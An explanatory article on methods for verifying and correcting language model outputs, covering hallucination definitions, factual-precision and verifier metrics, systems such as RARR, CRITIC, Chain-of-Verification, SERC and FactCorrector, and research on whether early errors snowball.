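# Real-time verification and correction of language model outputs: methods, measured effects and costs

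## What verifying and correcting a language model's output involves

Verifying and correcting a language model's output means checking what the model has written against evidence and changing the parts that fail. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but the way a model produces text does not guarantee that they are correct. Researchers and developers therefore add a verifier, a component that checks the text. The verifier can be another model, the same model prompted again, an ordinary program, or a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

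The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) distinguishes preventing false output, by changing the training data or the training itself, from detecting and repairing it. Verify-and-correct systems detect and repair false output, usually without changing the trained model.

### How a model writes, and why fluent text can be false

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. As *AdaSD* (2025), a paper on faster generation, describes the loop, the new token joins the text and becomes part of the input for the next step, until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a passage of L tokens is therefore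 a product, which *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) writes out with the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it, and the product does not measure whether the text is true. Suppose a model is writing the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and taught at Oxford." Many biographies of famous scientists follow "taught at" with "Oxford". Curie taught in Paris, but the sentence is just as grammatical either way. Once "Oxford" is in the text, every later token depends on it, so the next sentence may describe students she never had. This is called error propagation, or snowballing in some papers.

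It is tempting to blame the word-by-word procedure for the falsehoods themselves. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the cause lies deeper, in fitting a model to the distribution of text at all. Their proof connects writing to an easier task, sorting strings of text into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting: count a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the sorting goes badly, the model must be giving too much probability to errors, and will sometimes write them. In symbols:

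err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of strings the model misclassifies as valid or invalid when half are valid and half are random errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. For birthdays, the ratio is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and δ tends to be small after the first stage of training. No pattern helps to tell a right birthday from a wrong one. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already established a similar bound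 for arbitrary facts.

A model can avoid the bound through abstention, which means declining to answer instead of risking a false statement. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and later training could teach a model to do so when it lacks the fact. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage abstention because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point more, on average, than abstaining. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

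Some newer tests, such as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, deduct points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. Two Google models have the lowest rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Models can evidently learn to decline to answer a single factual question. Long answers are harder because they mix right and wrong statements, and withholding the whole answer also discards the right ones.

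### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the relevant source. The definition has two parts because the word's meaning has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. It was then used in summarization and later, as models began answering general questions, for false claims about the world.

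The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations comes from research on summarization and is still in use. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people mark up machine summaries of BBC articles, including one about Zac Goldsmith's entry into the race for mayor of London. One summary called Goldsmith's rival, Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor". This is an intrinsic hallucination because Khan and the office both appear in the article, but the summary combined them wrongly. Another summary mentioned a "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic hallucination because the first name appears nowhere in the article. Later papers often use simpler definitions, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor refutes.

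An extrinsic statement can still be true. One summary correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article never mentioned the year. A statement can also match its source and be false, if the source is wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a supplied document that dates Google's founding to 2001. Answering "2001" would be faithful to the document but false, while "1998" would be true but unfaithful. Which answer counts as the error depends on the task. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants the contract's figures, even if they are wrong, but someone who asks when Google was founded wants the actual year.

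Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, and class everything else as a problem of "factuality". If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games, its answer is out of date but is not a hallucination under this definition. They separate the two problems because the remedies differ. A model can avoid inventing facts by abstaining, but it needs new documents to correct outdated knowledge. Still, the wider definition, which covers both problems, suits checking systems better, because a verifier can rarely search the training data and a user who reads "Tokyo" is misinformed whatever the cause.

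Anyone who builds a system to verify a language model's output has to choose a reference to check it against. Liu and colleagues point out that every use of the word "hallucination" assumes an account of what is true, a part of that account available to the model, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. For example, a model might be given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, answer that Holmes is fictional and has none. A summarization researcher may mark that as a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher may not. A claim that a method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" therefore means little unless the reader knows which standard was used to identify them.

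### Claims, verdicts and factual precision

A claim is the smallest piece of a text that can be true or false by itself, and the sentence about Curie contains four. Suppose the reference is an encyclopedia entry that gives her birth and her prizes and places all of her university teaching in Paris. The verifier compares each claim with the entry and returns a verdict:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
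| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | supported |
| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. | supported |
| Marie Curie taught at Oxford. | contradicted |

If the entry did not mention her teaching, the last verdict would be "not enough information". Either way, the reference supports three of the four claims, so the sentence has a factual precision of 3/4.

The best-known version of this measure is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). It calculates the share of claims in each answer that are supported, then averages this over a model's answers, excluding those where the model abstains. The calculation assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because these conditions roughly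 hold there. The measure also ignores omissions, so an answer that said only "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would score 1.

Researchers disagree about how to label claims when there isn't enough information to judge them. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) label claims with "insufficient information" as hallucinated. Liu and colleagues argue that a claim nobody can evaluate should stay "unknown". The first approach penalizes true but minor details that the reference omits, such as the Curies' cycling honeymoon, while the second misses fabrications that are too obscure to check.

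### Measuring the verifier

Factual precision grades the text. Verifiers make mistakes of their own, and grading them takes a different set of numbers. Imagine 100 claims, of which 20 are false, and a verifier that flags 24:

| | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 |
| Passed | 4 | 72 |

The verifier's precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 16/24, or 67%. Its recall is the share of false claims that it flags, here 16/20, or 80%. Its false positive rate is the share of true claims that it flags, here 8/80, or 10%.

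Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose the same verifier checks a better model, which gets only 5 claims in 100 wrong. If its recall and false positive rate are unchanged, the verifier catches 4 of the 5 errors but also flags about 9 or 10 of the 95 true claims, so its precision falls to roughly 30%. As models improve, a growing share of an unchanged verifier's flags are therefore false alarms.

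Real figures can look much like invented ones. To make training data for their probes, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, label the names, dates and citations in long answers. When they tested this labeling on passages with planted errors, Claude caught 729 of the 904 errors (80.6% recall) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

Many verifiers return a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a claim is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUC, the area under the curve that plots one against the other, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If a verifier gives the Curie claims suspicion scores of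 0.05 for Warsaw, 0.40 for 1867, 0.10 for the prizes and 0.30 for Oxford, the false claim, Oxford, outranks two of the three true ones and the AUC is 2/3.

### The four choices

Every verify-and-correct system settles four things: what unit it checks, what evidence it uses, when it checks, and what it does after a failure.

Sentences are a coarse unit for checking because one sentence can mix true and false claims. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied in 2023, a sentence carried 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The Curie sentence would fail as a whole because of its last three words. Splitting text into claims solves this but takes more computation. Obeso and colleagues noted in 2025 that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. The system must also wait for the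 sentence to end before extracting claims, and the rewritten claims no longer line up with the original tokens. Obeso and colleagues instead check entities (names such as "Oxford", dates and citations), whose tokens a system can score as they appear. But a false sentence like "Curie never won a prize" contains no suspicious name or date, so an entity checker may find nothing to mark. In mathematics, the natural unit is a step of reasoning. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, pick out the equations in a model's working and check each by itself, which exposes a wrong sign but not a misreading of the problem.

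Evidence can come from documents, a search engine, a program that calculates both sides of an equation, or the model itself. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) turns each key detail of a sentence into a yes-or-no question, such as "Did Marie Curie teach at Oxford?", and in one version the same model answers it from memory. A probe estimates from the model's internal activations whether a token belongs to a false statement. The choice of evidence limits which corrections are possible, because a probe may mark "Oxford" as doubtful but the correct answer, "Paris", has to come from a source.

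Post-generation checking starts once the whole answer is written, when later sentences may already rest on an early mistake. During-generation checking starts while the model is still writing. Some systems pause the model after each sentence until the check is complete. Others check asynchronously, letting the model continue unless a check fails. Labels in the literature can be misleading about when checking happens. *A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination Mitigation Techniques in Large Language Models* (Tonmoy, Zaman and colleagues, 2024) sorts systems by when they retrieve documents and lists LLM-Augmenter under "before generation", although that system checks each draft only after the model has written it.

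When a check fails, a system can correct the claim, rewrite or delete the sentence, attach a warning, or abstain. A system that works during generation can also roll back, discarding recent text and resuming from an earlier point. The table shows how four systems combine these options.

| System | Unit | Evidence | Moment | After a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Augmenter, in the survey by Tonmoy and colleagues | whole draft answer | retrieved documents | after the draft | send feedback and generate again |
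| EVER, by Kang and colleagues | key details in a sentence | the model's own answers, or web search | after each sentence | revise or rewrite; if doubt remains, warn or abstain |
| Elimelech and colleagues | equation | a computer algebra program | while the model keeps writing | roll back to the faulty step, point out the error, resume |
| Obeso and colleagues | token, grouped into entities | the model's internal activations | as each token appears | abstain |

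### Neighboring techniques

Retrieval-augmented generation fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model before it writes. This provides better material but does not by itself check the output, and Kang and colleagues observe that long answers still contain errors of detail. Retrieval is easy to combine with verification, since the documents fetched for writing can also be used as evidence when checking the answer.

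Other methods act on the choice of each token. Some adjust the probabilities to try to favor true continuations, such as DoLa, which Kang and colleagues use as a point of comparison. Others forbid certain tokens. Elimelech and colleagues cite PICARD, which rejects any token that would break the grammar of a database query, though a grammatical query can still retrieve the wrong data. Neither approach extracts a claim and returns a verdict on it, so neither identifies errors to report to the user or correct afterward.

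Speculative decoding causes the most confusion, because its literature often uses the word "verify". Generating K tokens normally takes K consecutive runs of a large model. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single run. A drafted token is kept if the large model gives it a probability p at least as high as the small model's probability q. For example, if the small model gives "Oxford" a probability of 0.5 and the large model gives it 0.6, "Oxford" is always kept. If p is lower than q, the token is rejected with probability 1 − p/q, and a replacement is drawn from a corrected distribution. This rule speeds up generation while guaranteeing that the output has exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had generated it alone.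 *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the large model as verifying whether it could have generated the draft itself.

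## Checking a finished answer against sources

Most systems that check a finished answer against sources split it into claims, look for evidence on each one, compare the claim with the evidence, and then edit the answer where the two disagree. A mistake at one step tends to carry through to the end. To see how, suppose a model has written: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and taught at Oxford. She left there in 1934."

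### One answer, step by step

The system first prompts a language model to list the claims, and gets four from the first sentence and one from the second. The last, "She left there in 1934", can't be checked by itself because it doesn't identify "she" or "there". Another prompt therefore rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. In *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), a component called the Reviser does this by replacing pronouns and incomplete names with the full names used elsewhere in the answer. Here it would produce "Marie Curie left Oxford in 1934", so two claims would now contain the Oxford error.

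To check a claim, a neutral question is a better search query than the claim itself, which tends to bring up pages that agree with it. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) searched for the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches" and found an article repeating the point about California. When they searched for "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article in which South Carolina had overtaken California.

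A search returns whole pages, but the verifier needs a passage. Gao and colleagues' RARR system takes five web pages per question, slides a four-sentence window down each page and keeps the single most relevant window. If that window covers Curie's childhood and the claim is about something else, the verifier misses the evidence it needs even when the search has found the right page.

RARR prompts a language model to write the answer that the text being checked implies ("Oxford") and the answer that the source passage implies ("Paris"), and then to say whether they agree. FactCorrector instead uses a model that labels the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.

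If the text and the passage disagree, RARR prompts the model to identify the wrong words before rewriting them, which keeps the change small. It also discards any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text. The first sentence should become "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and taught in Paris", with only the last phrase changed.

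When the result is still wrong, the output alone rarely shows which step failed. Huang (2026) reviews 116 works in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* and suggests isolating the cause by giving the model a passage known to be right, substituting a plausible false one, or moving the passage elsewhere in the prompt.

### Three early systems

RARR, CRITIC and Chain-of-Verification date from 2022 and 2023, and their experiments used models that are now far out of date. Most later methods reuse their designs, and researchers have since rerun all three on newer models.

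Gao and colleagues built RARR to add sources to any model's output and correct whatever the sources did not support. They measured both attribution and preservation, because an editor could get a perfect attribution score by replacing the draft with any web page and citing that page. Attribution was the share of sentences that human raters found fully supported by the retrieved passages. Preservation included a human judgment of whether the edited text completely kept the original intent. They compared RARR with EFEC, an editor trained on Wikipedia passages, and gave both the same evidence for 150 drafts of each kind.

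| Drafts | Attribution before editing | RARR: attribution after | RARR: intent kept | EFEC: attribution after | EFEC: intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% | 48.3% | 16.0% |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% | 51.7% | 6.0% |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% |

EFEC scores better on attribution largely because it often reduced a passage to one sentence, which is easier to support than four. RARR preserved the intent but left more than half of the sentences without full support. Gao and colleagues showed that better editing was possible by correcting 30 of the factual answers by hand until the evidence fully supported them, while still preserving 88% of the text.

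The separate verdict step also mattered, because without it RARR edited the text after every retrieved passage, whether or not the two disagreed. One draft said ocean currents brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The search returned a general passage on invasive species arriving in ships' ballast water, and the editor changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water".

In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a model answered a question, criticized its own answer while running Google searches, and then wrote a new answer based on the criticism. It read at most 400 characters of the top page from each search. It could revise up to three times and stopped once the answer no longer changed. With the ChatGPT of early 2023, on 500 questions from each of three collections, CRITIC raised F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, by an average of 7.7 points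 out of 100. When the model had to make up its own evidence instead of searching, the gain fell to 2.3 points, and an older OpenAI model gained nothing.

The loop depends on the model following its instructions, and newer models have not always done so. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues ran CRITIC on explanatory answers with four open models. It raised factual precision with three of them, but with the fourth, gpt-oss-120b, precision fell from 0.62 to 0.58.

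### Why Chain-of-Verification hides the draft

Chain-of-Verification uses no outside sources, but source-based systems have since adopted an idea from it. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) prompt one model four times. The model writes a draft, plans questions to test it, answers them, and uses the answers to write a final version.

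The third step needs care because the model can repeat the draft's errors when it answers the verification questions. If the prompt still contains the draft's claim that Marie Curie taught at Oxford, the model is more likely to answer "Oxford" when asked "Where did Marie Curie teach?" Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore put each question in a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other answers. The model then uses another prompt to check the new answer against the draft for conflicts.

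The method assumes that a model may get a fact wrong in the middle of a long text even if it can answer a separate question about that fact correctly. There was good evidence for this. When Llama 65B was asked to list, for example, politicians born in Boston, about 17% of the names it gave were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions correctly when asked about the names one at a time. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, to which models tended to answer yes regardless of the truth. This is a reason for caution about EVER, which uses yes-or-no questions.

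On biographies, the uncorrected Llama 65B had a FActScore (the percentage of facts supported by a source) of 55.9%. Chain-of-Verification raised this to 60.8% when the model planned and answered its checking questions in the same prompt, to 63.7% when it answered them without seeing the draft, and to 71.4% when it also explicitly compared the answers with the draft. In that last version, the average biography had 12.3 facts, down from 16.6. Multiplying these averages suggests that supported facts fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 per biography and unsupported ones from 7.3 to 3.5, so the method mostly removed errors and seldom replaced them with something true.

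*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a model without outside data may confirm its own wrong answer. In *SERC*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) reran the method on two small recent models, and it lowered the FActScore of both, from 59.8% to 55.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 48.5% to 46.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. When they added search results to the method, the scores rose to 72.7% and 74.3%.

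### SERC: the draft as a noisy message

SERC borrows its design from low-density parity-check codes, which protect data sent over unreliable connections. The sender adds extra bits to a message so that certain small groups of bits always have an even sum. If noise flips a bit, the groups containing it have odd sums, and the receiver uses the pattern of odd groups to work out which bit to flip back. Kim and colleagues treat the ideal answer as the message, the language model as the noisy connection and the draft as what arrived. The analogy is loose because a draft contains no extra bits that would reveal an error. The checks have to come from a web search, and the mathematical guarantees of the codes do not carry over.

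SERC writes one query for all the facts in a sentence, an idea taken from parity checks, which each cover a group of bits. For the Curie sentence, it runs one search covering her birth, prizes and teaching instead of four separate searches. The verifier then labels each fact as supported, contradicted or not found. SERC corrects the contradicted facts, deletes those not found, and rewrites the sentence from the remaining facts. It keeps the original sentence out of the prompt for the same reason that Chain-of-Verification hides the draft.

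Correcting one fact can leave errors in other claims that depend on it. RARR once changed the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but kept the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. SERC's correction prompt instructs the model to update whatever depends on the changed fact. When one draft described Josh Mansour as a cricket player known for fast bowling, SERC changed his sport to rugby league and replaced the bowling with "strong ball-carrying skills".

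The other feature guards against a draft about the wrong person. Before checking details, SERC compares the subject of the draft with the subject of the search results and starts again from the search results if they differ. In one example, the model mistook the ornithologist Fernando da Costa Novaes for a footballer. With this step switched off, the final biography called him an "ornithologist and former attacking midfielder".

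Kim and colleagues tested SERC on biographies against several competing methods. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. The last two columns are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying the average number of facts by the FActScore.

| Method | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected draft | 59.8% | 23.9 | 14.3 | 9.6 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 55.5% | 17.2 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
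| Chain-of-Verification with search | 72.7% | 17.7 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| RARR | 80.0% | 23.0 | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| SERC | 85.7% | 18.5 | 15.9 | 2.7 |

On the smaller model, SERC had the highest precision but RARR left more supported facts in the answer, so the better choice depends on whether a false statement does more harm than a missing one. SERC used about a third more tokens than RARR on that model. With Qwen2.5-14B, SERC did better on both measures, with a FActScore of 81.5% against RARR's 76.5% and more facts per biography.

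The evidence for the individual parts of SERC is weaker. Kim and colleagues tested the system with parts switched off on a sample of 20 biographies, but the figures they give for the full system on this sample are identical to those from the main test, and the score of the uncorrected drafts changes from one comparison to the next. The gain they report from grouping facts under one query may therefore be partly due to differences in how difficult the biographies were.

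### FactCorrector and tiered retrieval

FactCorrector, built at IBM, evaluates passages together, whereas RARR processes them one at a time. It draws a graph that links each claim to the passages that support or contradict it, links passages to one another, and assigns each link a probability. It then uses the graph to calculate how likely each claim is to be true. A claim counts as true if its probability is above 0.5, false if it is below, and unverified if it is exactly 0.5. The editing model receives the false claims with all the passages linked to them, and an instruction to drop the unverified claims. The cycle repeats until precision is high enough or stops rising.

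Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested FactCorrector on 200 explanatory answers, about half of them from Reddit and half written by a model told to include errors. Average factual precision rose from 0.78 to 0.97 with Llama 3.3 70B, and from 0.62 to 0.84 with gpt-oss-120b. These figures overstate the improvement, because the same component guided the corrections and scored the final text, and FactCorrector keeps a revision only if that component's score goes up. Asking Llama to correct the answers from memory raised precision to 0.95, perhaps because the model had seen the Reddit threads in training.

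The results were less favorable when people checked them. In 30 answers, FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the incorrect claims but lost 27.7% of the correct ones. An average answer had 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones, so the system fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 correct claims per answer. The balance between errors fixed and correct claims lost gets worse as drafts improve. On history answers that were already about 89% precise or better, FactCorrector changed precision very little, and most rival methods lowered it.

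Tiered retrieval searches trusted sources before the open web. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first answers without searching and scores its own claims. If the score is high enough, the system returns the answer without checking it against sources. Otherwise it identifies the subject of the question, searches trusted archives for that subject, such as medical databases, discards irrelevant documents and writes a new answer from the rest. It then splits this answer into claims and checks them against the documents. If too few pass, it tries the open web, and if that also fails, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

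Haque and colleagues put 650 questions from five collections to the tiered system and to the same model without search, and had a larger model pick the better answer. The tiered system won 83.7% of the time on questions about who held a post between two dates, but only 50.0% on general knowledge, where the small model often did well enough alone. The 83.7% figure is based on 86 questions, because the search service's quota ran out and invalidated the other 64. The experiment compared the system only with a model that had no search, so it shows that searching helps a small model, but not whether the tiers add anything to an ordinary search.

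About 14 of the losses involved a question with a false premise. When asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, for example, the system found reports of the 2022 victory, which was his first, and wrongly confirmed it as his second. Every claim about 2022 had a good source, but no step in the pipeline checked the question itself.

### Commercial services

Companies now sell the verdict and editing steps as a service. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, part of its Azure cloud platform, checks a text only against documents the customer supplies. The customer also specifies whether the text is a summary or an answer to a question, and whether the subject is medical or general. The fast mode returns only a verdict, grounded or ungrounded. A slower mode explains which segments lack support and why.

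Microsoft's service can also return a corrected text if the customer turns that option on. For example, if a summary gives a patient's name as Kevin and the record has Jane, the service changes the name to Jane. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024) announced the feature as a preview on a Microsoft blog in September 2024, and the documentation still labels it a preview. The documentation gives no error rates and advises customers to make sure their sources are accurate and up to date. Google's Vertex AI platform has a similar feature that draws on Google Search, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*.

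One of Microsoft's examples shows why the advice is needed. A customer asks for the current interest rate, and a chatbot answers 5%. The supplied document reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service corrects the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%" and drops the date. The new answer matches the document, but anyone who asks in a later year may get an old rate presented as current.

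### Hard cases

Sometimes a draft contains a true claim that no retrieved page mentions, such as the Curies' cycling honeymoon. RARR tends to keep such claims, so it also keeps invented ones. SERC and FactCorrector delete them. Some checkers don't distinguish missing evidence from contradiction. The instructions in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) tell a Wikipedia-based checker to return "unsupported" both when Wikipedia contradicts a claim and when it contains no evidence. Common knowledge can also lack a source. Gao and colleagues found that RARR struggled to support "Video games require electricity", because hardly anyone writes that down. A system that deletes every claim it can't find will remove the most true claims on topics its sources barely cover.

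Checking an answer against sources can introduce errors when a source is wrong or the verifier misreads it. If an encyclopedia misprinted Curie's birth year as 1876, every system described here could replace the correct 1867 with it. For this reason, Gao and colleagues avoid calling their method fact-checking. Tiered retrieval offers some protection by trying trusted archives first, though these can also be out of date. Perhaps more often, the page is accurate and the system misreads it. One draft correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV.

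When sources disagree, RARR's final text may depend on the order in which it reads them, because it edits after each passage and a later passage can undo an earlier correction. FactCorrector's graph avoids this problem. In a simplified version of its arithmetic, a claim starts at even odds and every page is treated as reliable. A page that supports the claim with probability 0.9 multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a page that contradicts it with the same probability divides them by 9. One page of each kind leaves the claim at a probability of 0.5, so it remains unverified. A second contradicting page lowers the odds to 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1, and the system then treats the claim as false. But Huang warns that several retrieved pages may go back to a single article. If the second contradicting page is a reworded copy of the first, the system counts the same evidence twice.

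Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested how FactCorrector handles conflicting sources. They gave it 100 claims assumed to be true, with passages for and against each, and used another model to judge whether it preserved each claim's meaning. It did so for 87% of the claims when it ran on Mixtral, 78% on Granite and 60% on Llama. Labeling passages with their origin might help a model decide which to trust, but the measured effect so far is small. In one experiment that Huang reviews, such labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another.

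Some claims can be checked only by combining passages. "Curie won her first Nobel Prize before she turned 40" is true, but one page may give her birth in 1867 and another the prize in 1903. A verifier that compares the claim with one passage at a time cannot confirm it from either. FactCorrector's graph does not obviously solve the problem, because it too judges each passage separately against the claim before combining the results. CRITIC can use the results of one search to write the next, and on questions that require combining facts it raised ChatGPT's F1 from 42.8 to 52.9, still by far the lowest of its three results. Huang describes a weakness of such chained searches. If the first search settles on the wrong person, the later ones can produce a consistent, well-sourced answer about that person.

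No source can establish an opinion as fact. If the draft calls Curie the greatest scientist of her century, a search will find pages that agree, and the verifier may return "supported". If a search finds no support for an opinion, SERC will delete the sentence even though it was never a factual claim. It makes sense to separate out opinions before searching, but they are hard to tell from factual claims. Gao and colleagues contrast "Frozen is a scary movie", a general statement that many people would dispute, with "I got scared watching Frozen", for which the speaker is the only possible source. They don't make such distinctions in their own scoring, and mark down even "I agree" for lacking a citation.

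## Checking each sentence before the next one is written

In the Curie draft, the model wrote that she taught at Oxford, and this error led it to write next that she left Oxford in 1934. A system that waits for the finished answer has to find and correct both statements. A system that checks each sentence as soon as it ends could change "at Oxford" to "in Paris" before the model writes the next sentence, which would then be about Paris.

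The argument for checking early assumes that early errors cause later ones, that a checker can recognize an error from the text so far, that the replacement is better than the original, and that the model then writes a better continuation. Any system that verifies and corrects text needs accurate verdicts and good replacements. The added benefit of checking early depends on whether errors spread and whether a correction stops them, and the evidence on both is mixed.

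### Do early errors cause later ones?

The term "snowballing" comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, asking whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always opened with "Yes" or "No" and then justified it. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 9,677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 answered no. Tested this way, ChatGPT recognized 67% of the false claims in its own justifications and GPT-4 recognized 87%, so the models had apparently made many of these claims to stay consistent with an answer they had already given.

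Zhang and colleagues chose questions that were likely to make a model commit to an answer in its first word but took several steps to work out. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to 10% or less on the prime number questions and 30% or less on the flight questions. Many newer models reason before they answer, so this kind of snowballing is probably rarer now. The finding also may not apply much to biographies, where few sentences are written to justify the first one.

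The usual evidence that one error causes another in ordinary prose is that false sentences tend to follow false sentences. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in articles written by GPT-3.5. But a model that knows little about an obscure footballer will get many sentences wrong even if none of them affects the next. To show causation, researchers have to change an early sentence and see what happens to the later ones.

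In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, write biographies. They then falsified the first sentence of each and had the model continue from the falsified version. In one biography, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The table gives the factual precision of each part.

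| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Falsified | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The planted errors had almost no effect on what followed. The test may understate the problem, because little in a biography depends on an exact birth date, whereas an error such as "taught at Oxford" could lead to further sentences about Oxford. In the unaltered biographies, Zhao and colleagues also marked each claim 0 if supported and 1 if not, and calculated the correlation between each mark and later ones. It was about 0.1 for the next claim and close to zero for claims after that.

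Longer answers were still less accurate, with precision falling from about 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to "facts exhaustion", in which the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to add less reliable ones. To support this, they compared 400 words on one part of a life with 200 words on each of two parts, keeping the overall coverage of topics equal. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with 400 words on one topic and 88.3% with 200 words on each. The length of the preceding text made no difference by itself. If exhaustion is the main cause, correcting an early sentence will do little to improve later ones, and a shorter answer or more source material would help more.

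Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a stronger link in open models, which anyone can download and run. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a supported one, and in a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model got about 29% of claims wrong after a supported claim, which implies a rate near 50% after a false one. This gap of 21 percentage points corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2, about twice what Zhao and colleagues measured in GPT-4o. To limit the influence of difficult topics, Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers with both true and false claims, and the link remained. But such answers can still be mostly right or mostly wrong, so the topic may explain part of the link.

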